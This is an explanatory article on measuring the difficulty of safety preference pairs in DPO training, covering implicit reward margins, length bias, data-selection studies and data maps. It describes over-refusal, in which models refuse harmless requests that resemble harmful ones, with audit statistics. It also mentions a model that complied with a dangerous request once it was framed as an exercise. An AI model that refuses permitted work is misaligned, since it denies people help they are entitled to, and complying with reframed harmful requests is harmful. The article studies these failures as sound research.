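# Measuring the difficulty of individual safety training examples with psychometric models

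## What is a safety preference pair, and in what ways can one be hard?

During post-training, the stage after the initial training on text, developers teach language models to refuse harmful requests. Much of that teaching relies on preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, a better one (the chosen answer) and a worse one (the rejected answer). In a safety pair, the prompt is a harmful request, the chosen answer is safe, and the rejected answer is unsafe. A training set holds thousands of these pairs, and models learn some of them far more easily than others.

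Exam boards have a similar problem with their questions and a mature tool for it, item response theory. This family of statistical models from psychometrics (the science of mental testing) uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. Researchers can treat language models as the test-takers and harmful requests as the questions. Whether the resulting estimates are useful depends on what "hard" means for a safety pair, and it can mean at least four things.

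### What goes into a pair

In a mild case, a user says his neighbour is away and asks how to open the lock on the neighbour's front door. The rejected answer explains how to pick it. The chosen answer declines, and perhaps adds that the neighbour could send a locksmith.

The simplest safe answer is a bare refusal, and *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes safety training as pairing a chosen refusal with rejected harmful content. But Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that training on flat refusals makes a model's response depend too much on the apparent intent of the request. OpenAI's o3 model, which was trained to refuse, worked out a firing circuit for a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like a physics exercise, but refused when the same information was requested more bluntly. The alternative, which OpenAI built into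 GPT-5, rewards a model for being as helpful as the safety policy permits, so a broad overview of how car thieves work can count as a good answer. The pairs in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) similarly favour informative harmless answers over terse refusals.

Two preference pairs with the same prompt and label can still affect training differently, because the wording of the refusal also matters. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), human-written refusals, which the model would rarely have produced on its own, made it refuse too often and forget other skills. Refusals the model had generated itself taught it to decline unsafe requests without those side effects.

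Ordinary preference data often doesn't meet the definition of a safety pair. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) checked two popular datasets with a GPT-4o-mini judge. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen answers were unsafe, because "chosen" there means only the safer of two answers. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because annotators had often marked an answer down for being unhelpful. One rejected answer was a refusal to give out a senator's home address. After filtering, 10,931 of 92,840 pairs remained. Some bad pairs probably survived the filter. In a comparison on 200 model answers, the judge disagreed with human annotators on 14, and in 13 of those it had labelled an unsafe answer safe.

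Training on refusals also has a characteristic failure called over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a user who is locked out of his own house might ask for help and get a lecture on burglary. *XSTest* (2023) is a small, hand-written test suite that checks for over-refusal using safe prompts that a model ought to answer. A training set made up only of safety pairs doesn't prevent over-refusal, because a model could do well on every pair by refusing any request that looks harmful, including any that mentions a lock.

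The evidence is mixed on how closely over-refusal is correlated with safety. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of toxic ones. *Blind Refusal* (2026), however, cites a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal across 32 frontier models. The two studies used different models and scores, so both may be right about their own samples. Either way, a high refusal rate is weak evidence that a model has learned what its safety pairs were meant to teach.

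### How DPO trains on a pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r$ and that a labeller prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$ with probability $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The older approach estimates these rewards with a reward model, then trains the language model to earn a high reward. A penalty of strength $\beta$ discourages the language model from diverging from a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the starting model.

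DPO takes a short cut. For the model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty, one can write the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the implicit reward margin:

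$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]$$

The margin $m$ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one, scaled by $\beta$. The DPO loss on the pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, which shrinks as $m$ grows.

For the lock pair, let $\beta$ be 0.1. The trained model gives the refusal a log-probability of −42 and the lock-picking instructions −60. The reference model gives them −45 and −55. Training has raised the refusal's log-probability by 3 and lowered that of the instructions by 5, a difference of 8, so the margin is 0.8 and the loss is about 0.37. Before the first update the two models were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was about 0.69.

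Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(-m)$. The lock pair began with a weight of 0.5 and now has about 0.31. A pair that the model ranks in the wrong order by a large margin gets a weight close to 1. DPO therefore has a crude measure of difficulty built in, since it gives the most weight to the pairs with the lowest margins.

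The margin doesn't show whether the refusal became more or less probable, however. Log-probabilities of −50 and −68 would also give 0.8, but the refusal would then be less than a hundredth as probable as it was before training. Also, −42 is the log-probability of one exact wording of the refusal. The model can refuse or comply in countless other wordings that the loss on this pair doesn't include.

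### Four senses of "hard"

A pair may be hard because the model tends to comply with the request. The direct measure is the harmful rate, which is the share of several sampled answers to the prompt that a judge marks as harmful. This rate depends on the prompt and the model, while a variant used by Kumar and colleagues also takes into account the pair's safe and unsafe answers. They have the untrained model answer the prompt, turn all three answers into vectors with a small sentence encoder, and subtract the model's answer's similarity to the unsafe answer from its similarity to the safe one. A low or negative result marks a hard pair.

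A pair can also be hard because its two answers are difficult to tell apart. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) call a pair difficult when an already aligned model shows only a small implicit reward margin between the answers. The gap can also be measured with an outside judge's scores. For the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge model scored four sampled answers to each safety prompt from 1 to 5. The best answer became the chosen one and the worst became the rejected one, provided the best scored above 3 and the two differed by at least one point. This rule excludes ties but keeps a pair with scores of 5 and 4, whose rejected answer may well be safe.

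People can also disagree about the label. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that annotators often disagree about refusals, including when both answers are refusals and they only have to choose the better one. These disagreements could come from a vague labelling policy or a real difference in values, and more training won't resolve either.

Finally, the model may learn the pair late or never. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a pair's "learned step" as the point in training after which its margin stays above a threshold, set at 0.4. The lock pair's margin of 0.8 exceeds that threshold, but Gao, Li and colleagues trained with a $\beta$ of 0.01, which would reduce the margin to 0.08 for the same log-probabilities. Whether a pair counts as learned therefore depends on the training settings.

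Variations on the lock pair show that a pair can be hard in one sense and easy in another. Suppose the starting model nearly always explains how to pick the lock. That behavior is hard to change, but no annotator would hesitate over the label, and the two answers have little wording in common. Say the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −70 to the refusal and −50 to the instructions, and the trained model assigns −65 and −53. The instructions are still far more probable than the refusal, but the margin is again 0.8 and the loss again 0.37, so by those numbers the pair looks no harder than before.

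Something similar seems to have happened with a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that three attempts at DPO failed to stop the model from complying with harmful requests. It concludes that training margin and accuracy can be nearly perfect without any change in behaviour, at least when the model has a strong tendency to comply and the dataset is small.

Suppose the model always refuses, but the rejected answer is a polite refusal that reveals which tool would do the job. The difficulty is then in telling the two answers apart. If the user says instead that the neighbour asked him to water the plants and forgot to leave a key, annotators may disagree about whether the instructions are unsafe, while a cautious model always refuses. If someone translates the original pair into a language the model barely knows, annotators who read that language will agree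 at once, but the model may learn the pair very late.

Real data gives some support to these invented cases, though little of that data comes from safety pairs. Gao and colleagues sorted general preference pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss, which is the DPO loss on pairs that the scoring model had not trained on. They used this loss as a stand-in for the learned step that takes less compute. The three groups overlapped heavily in the gap between the two answers' scores, whether the scores came from a reward model or from GPT-4. So a model can fail to learn a pair even when an outside judge rates its two answers far apart.

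Disagreement and late learning appear to be related. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) compares several signals on 3,647 examples from a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Examples on which annotators disagreed tended to have higher loss and lower model confidence during training. Surface features such as sentence length, rare words and readability explained less than 5% of the variation in disagreement and less than 10% of the variation in any training signal. Human and machine difficulty differ even in mathematics, where answers are plainly right or wrong. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) finds that the error rate of a population of models correlates with human difficulty labels at only 0.35 on one problem set and 0.54 on another.

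### What a difficulty measure is for, and what it should pass

Developers may want to use difficulty to select data, dropping pairs that are too hard or skipping those that teach nothing new. The recipe in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* already does some of this selection by accident. It discards any prompt for which none of the sampled answers is safe, and those are the prompts where the model most consistently complies.

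Another is ordering the data from easy to hard, called curriculum learning. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020) gives two motives for it: to guide the model towards a better solution, and to keep it away from noisy examples, which tend to be hard. The second motive suggests using difficulty to find bad labels, though it is an imperfect detector. When Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of their pairs, training went no better, although a few of the very hardest did look mislabelled.

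The last use is balancing test sets. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model trained with ordinary DPO gave harmful answers to 28.9% of the prompts in one benchmark and 15.6% in another. A difficulty score for each prompt would help evaluators work out how much of such a gap comes from the prompts.

These jobs may call for different senses of "hard". Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, reviewed 107 curriculum strategies and concluded that many results cannot be compared because they rest on different notions of difficulty. There are four things to check about a measure, whichever sense it targets.

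A measure of difficulty should first be repeatable, so a second run with another random seed should rank the pairs in much the same way. The learned step does well by this standard. Gao and colleagues followed 300 test pairs through 40 runs, ten for each of four models, and found that the order of learning was consistent even when the seed and training data changed.

Validity is harder to establish, because even a plausible measure may not predict anything that matters, such as how a model behaves after training on the pair. Qi and colleagues found that training on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins beat training on the full dataset in more than two-thirds of their comparisons. Gao and colleagues got better models by discarding the half of the pairs with the highest validation loss. A high loss means a small or negative margin, so two closely related measures led to opposite advice.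 Neither study was about safety pairs in particular.

Difficulty scores also vary in how stable they are across models, which determines whether they can be reused. In their audit, Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal behaviour was more consistent within model families than between them. A score based on compliance may therefore carry over from one Llama model to another but not to Qwen. Model size matters too. Gao and colleagues found that a 7B model gained less from an ordering computed with a 3B model than from its own.

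These measures also differ in how much computation and human labor they require. Finding the exact step at which a pair is learned requires evaluating every pair after every update, so Gao and colleagues used validation loss instead, which still took six extra training runs. Measuring disagreement requires paying several annotators per pair. The similarity score of Kumar and colleagues requires far fewer resources, only a small encoder and one generated answer per prompt, but a different sampled answer could rank the pair differently.

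## Can loss or reward margin measure how hard a pair is?

For any one model, loss and implicit reward margin rank pairs by difficulty in the same order, because the loss always falls as the margin rises. For example, a margin of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.37, and a margin of −0.8 gives a loss of 1.17.

Ranking pairs by loss and ranking them by reward margin can give different orders only when the scores are averaged over several models. Suppose two scoring models give one pair margins of 2 and −1, and both give another pair a margin of 0.4. The first pair has the higher mean margin (0.5 against 0.4) but also the higher mean loss (0.72 against 0.51), because the loss rises steeply for negative margins and flattens out for positive ones. For margins close to zero, the loss curve is nearly straight, so the choice of measure hardly matters.

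It matters much more which model does the scoring, and whether that model has trained on the pair.

### The model behind the margin

Every margin is 0 before DPO begins, so we can't use margins to compare pairs until some model has trained. That model could be the one under development, a copy of it trained on other pairs, or an unrelated model that someone else aligned.

If the scoring model has trained on the pair, a low loss may only mean that the model has memorised the two answers. After one of the failed DPO runs in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, for instance, the model refused none of 16 harmful prompts it hadn't trained on. Validation loss avoids the memorisation problem by using only held-out pairs, but it still doesn't test what the model would write.

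Margins also change as training continues, so a ranking by margin describes one model at one point in training. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) measured margins on held-out pairs after one stage of DPO and again after the next, treating high-margin pairs as easy. The second stage raised some margins and lowered others, and the declines were concentrated among the helpfulness pairs that had been easiest.

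Margins can also change with the wording of an answer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute a score from the language model's internal representations. Even with the same data, loss function and starting model, the implicit reward model often generalised worse, including when the answers were worded differently. A paraphrased refusal could therefore get quite a different margin, even if its meaning is the same.

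### The gap between a judge's scores

Papers also use "reward margin" for the gap between two scores from a separate reward model or a judge, which is a different measurement from the implicit margin. A judge might give the refusal in the lock pair 9 out of 10 and the lock-picking instructions 1, a gap of 8. A model that has become more likely to give the instructions would have a negative implicit margin on the same pair, so the pair would be hard for that model even though it is easy for the judge.

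*Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between implicit and external margins in real data. Pairs with high implicit margins had external margins of every size, including strongly negative ones. Implicit margins from two Llama models, with 1B and 3B parameters, agreed much better with each other. External margins also depended on the reward model, and a pair with a wide gap under one strong model could be ambiguous under another.

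*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) uses both margins. It defines a pair's "alignment potential" as the distance from the model's current implicit margin to the external margin it ought to reach. The lock pair would score high, because the judge scores its two responses far apart and the model hasn't learned that difference. A pair of nearly identical refusals would score low, because there is little to learn. The implicit margin alone could be close to zero for both pairs.

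Li and Zhang (2025), in *2D-Curri-DPO*, prefer the judge's gap because it doesn't depend on the model in training. They also score the prompt separately by sampling ten answers and taking the standard deviation of their perplexities (how improbable each answer's wording is to a fixed outside model). Li, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *What Do LLMs Learn First?*, checked a similar prompt score against human ratings of 300 prompts and found a correlation of 0.58. A single loss or margin can't separate a confusing prompt from a subtle difference between answers. However, both papers use the absolute size of the judge's gap, so a pair counts as easy even when the judge strongly prefers the answer labeled as worse.

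A wide external gap does make training easier when researchers construct it deliberately. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and built 21 datasets from answers at different points in the score distribution. In one dataset, the chosen answer scored about two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer about two below. A Llama-3-8B model trained on those pairs reached a win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge compares the model's answers with a stronger model's. (This figure, like the other "length-controlled" win rates below, corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.) When the rejected answer was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.63%. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one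 gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, so an easy pair isn't necessarily useful.

In ordinary datasets the judge's gap seems to matter less. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) varied the minimum gap from one point to five, which cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-controlled win rate stayed between 36.60% and 38.99%. This isn't a clean test of difficulty, because the amount and mix of data also changed, but it gives little reason to think the exact gap matters.

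### Dropping the pairs with the highest loss

Three studies have used difficulty to decide how to train on a pair. Gao and colleagues leave out the hard pairs, Qi and colleagues train on nothing else, and Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep them but change the training objective. They don't mean the same thing by "hard":

| Study | A hard pair has | Scoring model | Treatment of the hardest pairs |
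|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | a high validation loss | copies of the model to be trained, each trained on half of the data | leave them out |
| Qi and colleagues | a low or negative implicit reward margin | a separate, already aligned model | train on these alone |
| Pang and colleagues | a small gap between a judge's ratings | the judge that rated the dataset | imitate the chosen answer |

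All three mostly use general preference data, such as UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs of AI-written answers with AI-assigned ratings.

Gao and colleagues start from the learned step. With their settings, the log-probability of the chosen answer must rise by 40 relative to that of the rejected one to meet the margin threshold. In the lock example, the trained model's gain was only 8.

Their substitute for learned step is validation loss, which takes less compute. To compute it, they split the dataset in half at random, train one model on each half, and use each model to score the half it wasn't trained on. They repeat this for three random splits, which gives six models and three losses per pair, and then average each pair's losses. For the four models they tested, the rank correlation between average validation loss and average learned step was 0.9258, 0.9227, 0.9336 and 0.9283.

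These correlations are good evidence that the measure requiring less compute can replace the one requiring more, but weaker evidence that either captures difficulty more broadly. The two ought to agree because both come from the same margin: one is when it crosses a threshold, and the other is its final value. Averaging over runs also removes noise that would lower the correlation in a single run.

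Selective DPO drops the hard pairs and trains on the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest validation loss, from easy to hard. Compared with ordinary DPO, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for a Mistral 7B model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. Most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, since training on the easy ones in random order worked about as well.

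Hard pairs may do damage because they are mislabelled. Flipping the labels on the hardest 40% didn't help, but that doesn't rule out label errors. If a quarter of those labels were wrong, flipping them all would spoil three pairs for every one it corrected. In a more selective test, Gao and colleagues flipped only the labels that a reward model scored as wrong, and the length-controlled win rate rose by less than one percentage point for both Mistral and Llama. So label errors that a reward model can detect probably explain only a small part of the damage.

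They argue instead that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. With Qwen-2.5 models trained on a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, the best share of the data to keep was 64% for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. Each figure is the peak of a curve fitted to ten runs. Larger models seem to benefit from harder pairs, though three sizes from one family are weak evidence for a general rule. A 7B model trained in the order chosen by a 3B model still did better than with ordinary DPO, though not as well as with its own order.

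The individual examples suggest that high loss can have causes other than limited model capacity. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected answer is gushing, childish and full of giggles, and the chosen answer is plain. In two of the three hardest, the styles are reversed. One prompt asks the model to punctuate a line of text. The rejected answer does just that, while the chosen answer adds a rambling description of a ferry route. A model that has learned from the other half of the data to score such answers low will have a high loss on these pairs, however capable it is.

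Validation loss therefore partly measures how far a pair goes against the rest of the dataset, which could distort the scores of safety pairs. A pair that prefers a refusal may look hard because the more helpful answer wins in nearly every other pair. If refusals dominate the dataset, pairs that teach a model to answer harmless questions about locks may look hard for the same reason.

Leaving out the pairs that score as hard can also make the model worse at a particular skill. Mathematics problems were common among the harder pairs, and the Mistral model scored 14.48 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after Selective DPO, compared with 30.4 after ordinary DPO. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.58. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the drop to answers in the wrong format, but the recovery suggests that the missing pairs mattered too. A developer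 who filtered safety data this way would want to know which kinds of harmful request the filter had removed.

### Keeping the pairs with the smallest margins

Qi and colleagues do nearly the opposite. They compute implicit reward margins with a publicly available aligned Llama-3 model and its pre-alignment checkpoint, then keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. They rank by signed value, so a pair with a margin of −5 comes before one with a margin of 0. The selection therefore starts with the pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order.

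Their theoretical argument fits a different selection rule from the one they use. It assumes that well-labelled pairs have margins of zero or more. Among those, the pairs nearest zero produce the strongest DPO updates and leave the model most uncertain about which answer is better. But the method puts pairs with negative margins first, and these would normally suggest a wrong label or a mistaken scoring model. The argument about update strength also applies to the model whose margins they measured, not the one they go on to train, which starts by giving every pair the same weight.

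The method nonetheless worked fairly well. They used it on four datasets of between 61,000 and 385,000 pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with DPO on the selected pairs had these length-controlled win rates:

| Dataset | Lowest 10% by margin | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
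| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

The advantage over a random tenth is consistent but small, between 0.9 and 1.3 points. On Skywork, even the random tenth beat the full dataset, so some of the gain there came from using less data.

They also trained reward models on the same selections and tested them on *RewardBench* (2024), which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Training on the full data gave the better total score for three of the four datasets. Across both kinds of training, the selected tenth beat the full data in 18 of the 28 comparisons in the results tables, or 64%, slightly less than the 67.5% that Qi and colleagues give in their text.

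The safety scores were more favourable. On all four datasets, the selected tenth gave the highest safety accuracy of any method, for example 84.5% on Skywork against 80.1% for the full data and 77.8% for a random tenth. In the safety part of *RewardBench*, a reward model should score refusal above compliance for dangerous and offensive requests, and compliance above refusal for harmless requests that only sound unsafe. This is a sensible test of whether a reward model can recognise a safe answer, but it doesn't measure whether a language model would give one.

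On SHP, selecting the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins gave a total score of 70.6%, but selecting the lowest 5% gave only 62.8%, and safety accuracy fell from 80.6% to 61.8%. Too little data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 5% of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the Skywork selection that did well. The lowest 5% probably contains many bad labels or unusable pairs, as the examples from Gao and colleagues suggest, although a random 5% would have been a useful comparison.

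Qi and colleagues report outperforming Selective DPO, but their comparison isn't a fair test of it. They describe the method as selecting pairs with large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which differs from ranking pairs by validation loss. They also limit it to 10% of the data, while Gao and colleagues kept half or more. The two studies therefore don't show which advice is better for the same model and dataset.

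### Training differently on pairs with small gaps

Pang and colleagues suspect that the DPO loss causes the problem, not the hard pairs themselves. When two answers are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, which is called likelihood displacement. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, avoids this. Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO on the pairs with wide rating gaps and then supervised fine-tuning on the rest.

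They first confirmed that small gaps are a problem for DPO. They drew 5,000 pairs from each of three bands of UltraFeedback, and the model trained on the widest gaps did best and the one trained on the narrowest did worst. They then set the threshold for a hard pair at a gap below 0.5, which sent 7,387 pairs to fine-tuning. With Llama-3-8B and GPT-4.1 as the judge, the AlpacaEval 2 results were:

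| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 |
| Selective DPO | 8.85 | 30.43 |
| MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 |

Selective DPO nearly doubled the raw win rate but did not improve the length-controlled one, which suggests that much of its advantage here came from longer answers. Gao and colleagues list a tendency towards long responses as a limitation.

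MixDPO's advantage over ordinary DPO is fragile. With the same Llama model, MixDPO scored 16.6% on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, while ordinary DPO scored 20.4%. Raising the gap threshold from 0.5 to 1 reduced MixDPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 6.48%, below that of ordinary DPO. In a separate test, Pang and colleagues simulated noisy ratings by swapping the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, which reduced the win rate to 8.72%.

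It is also unclear how much these results reflect difficulty. Fine-tuning ignores the rejected answer, so it uses a small-gap pair only as an example of a decent response. Many of the pairs with the smallest gaps are two acceptable answers with the same rating. For safety data, the equivalent would be to imitate the better of two similar refusals, which might well be useful but wouldn't teach the model why that refusal was better.

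The rating gap also can't simply replace validation loss, because its values overlapped so much between Gao and colleagues' easy and difficult groups. A wide gap is supposed to mean an easy pair and a high loss a hard one, so the two measures should correlate negatively if they agree. Pang and colleagues report a positive correlation and interpret it as agreement, but they may have reversed one of the scales.

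### Short refusals and long compliant answers

In safety pairs, refusals tend to be short and the harmful answers paired with them tend to be long, a complication that general preference data mostly lacks. In the preference data for *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a family of Portuguese language models, the totals for harmful prompts without written reasoning give averages of about 190 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per safe answer and 655 per compliant one. For the corresponding harmless prompts, the averages are much closer, at about 448 and 386.

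The implicit reward of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before token $t$. A small change per token adds up to a large reward if the answer is long enough.

Suppose a scoring model has become slightly more fluent than its reference and gives every token in both answers a log-probability 0.02 higher. With the average lengths from *Tucano 2 Cool*, the total log-probability rises by 3.8 for the refusal and 13.1 for the harmful answer. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the margin is −0.93 and the loss is 1.26, so the pair looks hard. If every token's log-probability is instead 0.02 lower, the margin is +0.93 and the loss is 0.33, so the same pair looks easy. The model has not learned anything about which answer is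 safe in either case. Both margins would be zero if the two answers were the same length.

Length also limits how much a refusal can add to the margin. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so a refusal that starts at −45 can contribute at most 45 to the difference, while the harmful answer's log-probability can fall almost without limit. At the $\beta$ that Gao and colleagues used, each word of the refusal would have to become nearly certain for the refusal alone to reach the 0.4 threshold. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer faster than it raises that of the chosen one when the chosen answer is already more probable, as a short refusal often is. A large margin on a safety pair may therefore mostly reflect a drop in the probability of one long harmful answer.

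Evidence on the size of the length effect comes from general data. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) regressed implicit rewards on answer length. Length explained 30–46% of the variance for answers that the trained models had generated, but little or none for answers like those in the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats this as a structural weakness of DPO-like methods, since longer answers accumulate more divergence from the reference model.

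Other work also finds that implicit reward tends to increase with length. When *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used implicit rewards to choose between a model's own answers, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. With a length penalty, they were 21 characters shorter on average. In *LaSeR* (2025), the implicit reward rose with the token count in all 32 sampled solutions to one competition mathematics problem.

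Validation loss should be less affected by this bias than margins from an unrelated model, because its scoring models train on the other half of the same dataset. Gao and colleagues found that their difficult pairs tended to have longer answers, but the overlap between groups was large. Using a separate reward model may not avoid this bias. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data, and found that longer answers strongly tended to score higher.

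An obvious correction is to divide each answer's reward by its number of tokens before subtracting:

$$m_{\text{norm}} = \frac{r(x,y_c)}{|y_c|} - \frac{r(x,y_r)}{|y_r|}$$

In the fluency example, this gives zero, as it should. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* uses a length-normalised margin for its easy and hard pairs. SimPO, a variant of DPO, uses per-token log-probabilities in training.

Qi and colleagues found that the correction made selection on Skywork slightly worse. The reward model's total score fell from 75.9% to 74.2%, and its safety accuracy from 84.5% to 82.7%. They suggest that normalising favours short answers in which a few tokens have extreme probabilities. Length alone didn't explain their method's success, since choosing the longest 10% of pairs gave a total score of only 73.0%.

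Those tests provide little evidence about safety pairs, however. In Skywork, the chosen and rejected answers average 2,057 and 2,337 tokens, so the two sums have a similar number of terms. In the harmful pairs of *Tucano 2 Cool*, the rejected answer is more than three times as long as the chosen one. Normalising by length also has a drawback for these pairs, because a model's first few words may determine whether it complies, and averaging over 655 tokens would dilute that part of the signal.

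Not every dataset has this imbalance. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and about 72–73% of each are refusals. Developers could also reduce the imbalance by writing fuller refusals, though extra length doesn't seem to make a refusal safer. Among the 998 refusals that *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* examined, longer ones tended to get slightly worse harmfulness scores.

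## What does watching a pair through training add?

A loss or a margin describes a pair at one point in training. Two pairs can finish training with the same loss of 0.37 even though one pair's margin settled early and the other's kept changing sign. Several measures use this history, which may contain information about a pair that the final loss doesn't.

### How a data map works

The best known of these measures come from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, who developed them for classifiers. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they record the probability $p_{i,e}$ that the model gives to the correct label of example $i$. After $E$ epochs they compute two numbers for each example:

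$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_{i,e} \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_{i,e}-\mu_i)^2}$$

The mean $\mu_i$ is the example's confidence and the standard deviation $s_i$ is its variability. A data map plots every example by these two numbers.

Most examples have high confidence and low variability, and these are called "easy-to-learn". Examples with low confidence and low variability are "hard-to-learn", because the model gives the correct label a low probability in every epoch. Those with high variability are "ambiguous", and they must have middling confidence because the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed $\sqrt{\mu_i(1-\mu_i)}$. An example with a confidence of 0.95 can't have a variability above 0.22. All three names describe one model's progress, so an "ambiguous" example may be clear to people.

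### What the original experiments found

Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped four datasets with RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that they trained as a classifier for five or six epochs. One was WinoGrande, about 40,000 sentences with a blank and two candidates to fill it. They then trained new models on different thirds of the data. They tested these models on held-out WinoGrande questions and on the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), a separately written set of similar questions. The accuracies were:

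| Training data | WinoGrande | WSC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 |

Training on the ambiguous third nearly matched training on the full dataset on WinoGrande and beat it on WSC. The WSC test has only 424 questions, so the 1.6-point gain is about seven questions, but the other datasets showed the same pattern. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, training on the ambiguous third raised accuracy on an adversarial test from 81.7% to 83.9%.

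When trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, the model did no better than chance, though training on a random sample of the same size succeeded. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones was enough for training to succeed.

The second set of experiments tested whether hard-to-learn examples are mislabelled. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the WinoGrande labels and retrained. Confidence fell on the flipped examples, and a simple classifier could identify them perfectly from confidence alone. The test favoured the classifier, because all the flipped examples came from the easy region. But the classifier also worked on real labels. It flagged about 15,000 of roughly 500,000 examples in SNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. When two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels,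 they judged 76% of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, against 4% of the others. For WinoGrande the figures were 67% and 13%.

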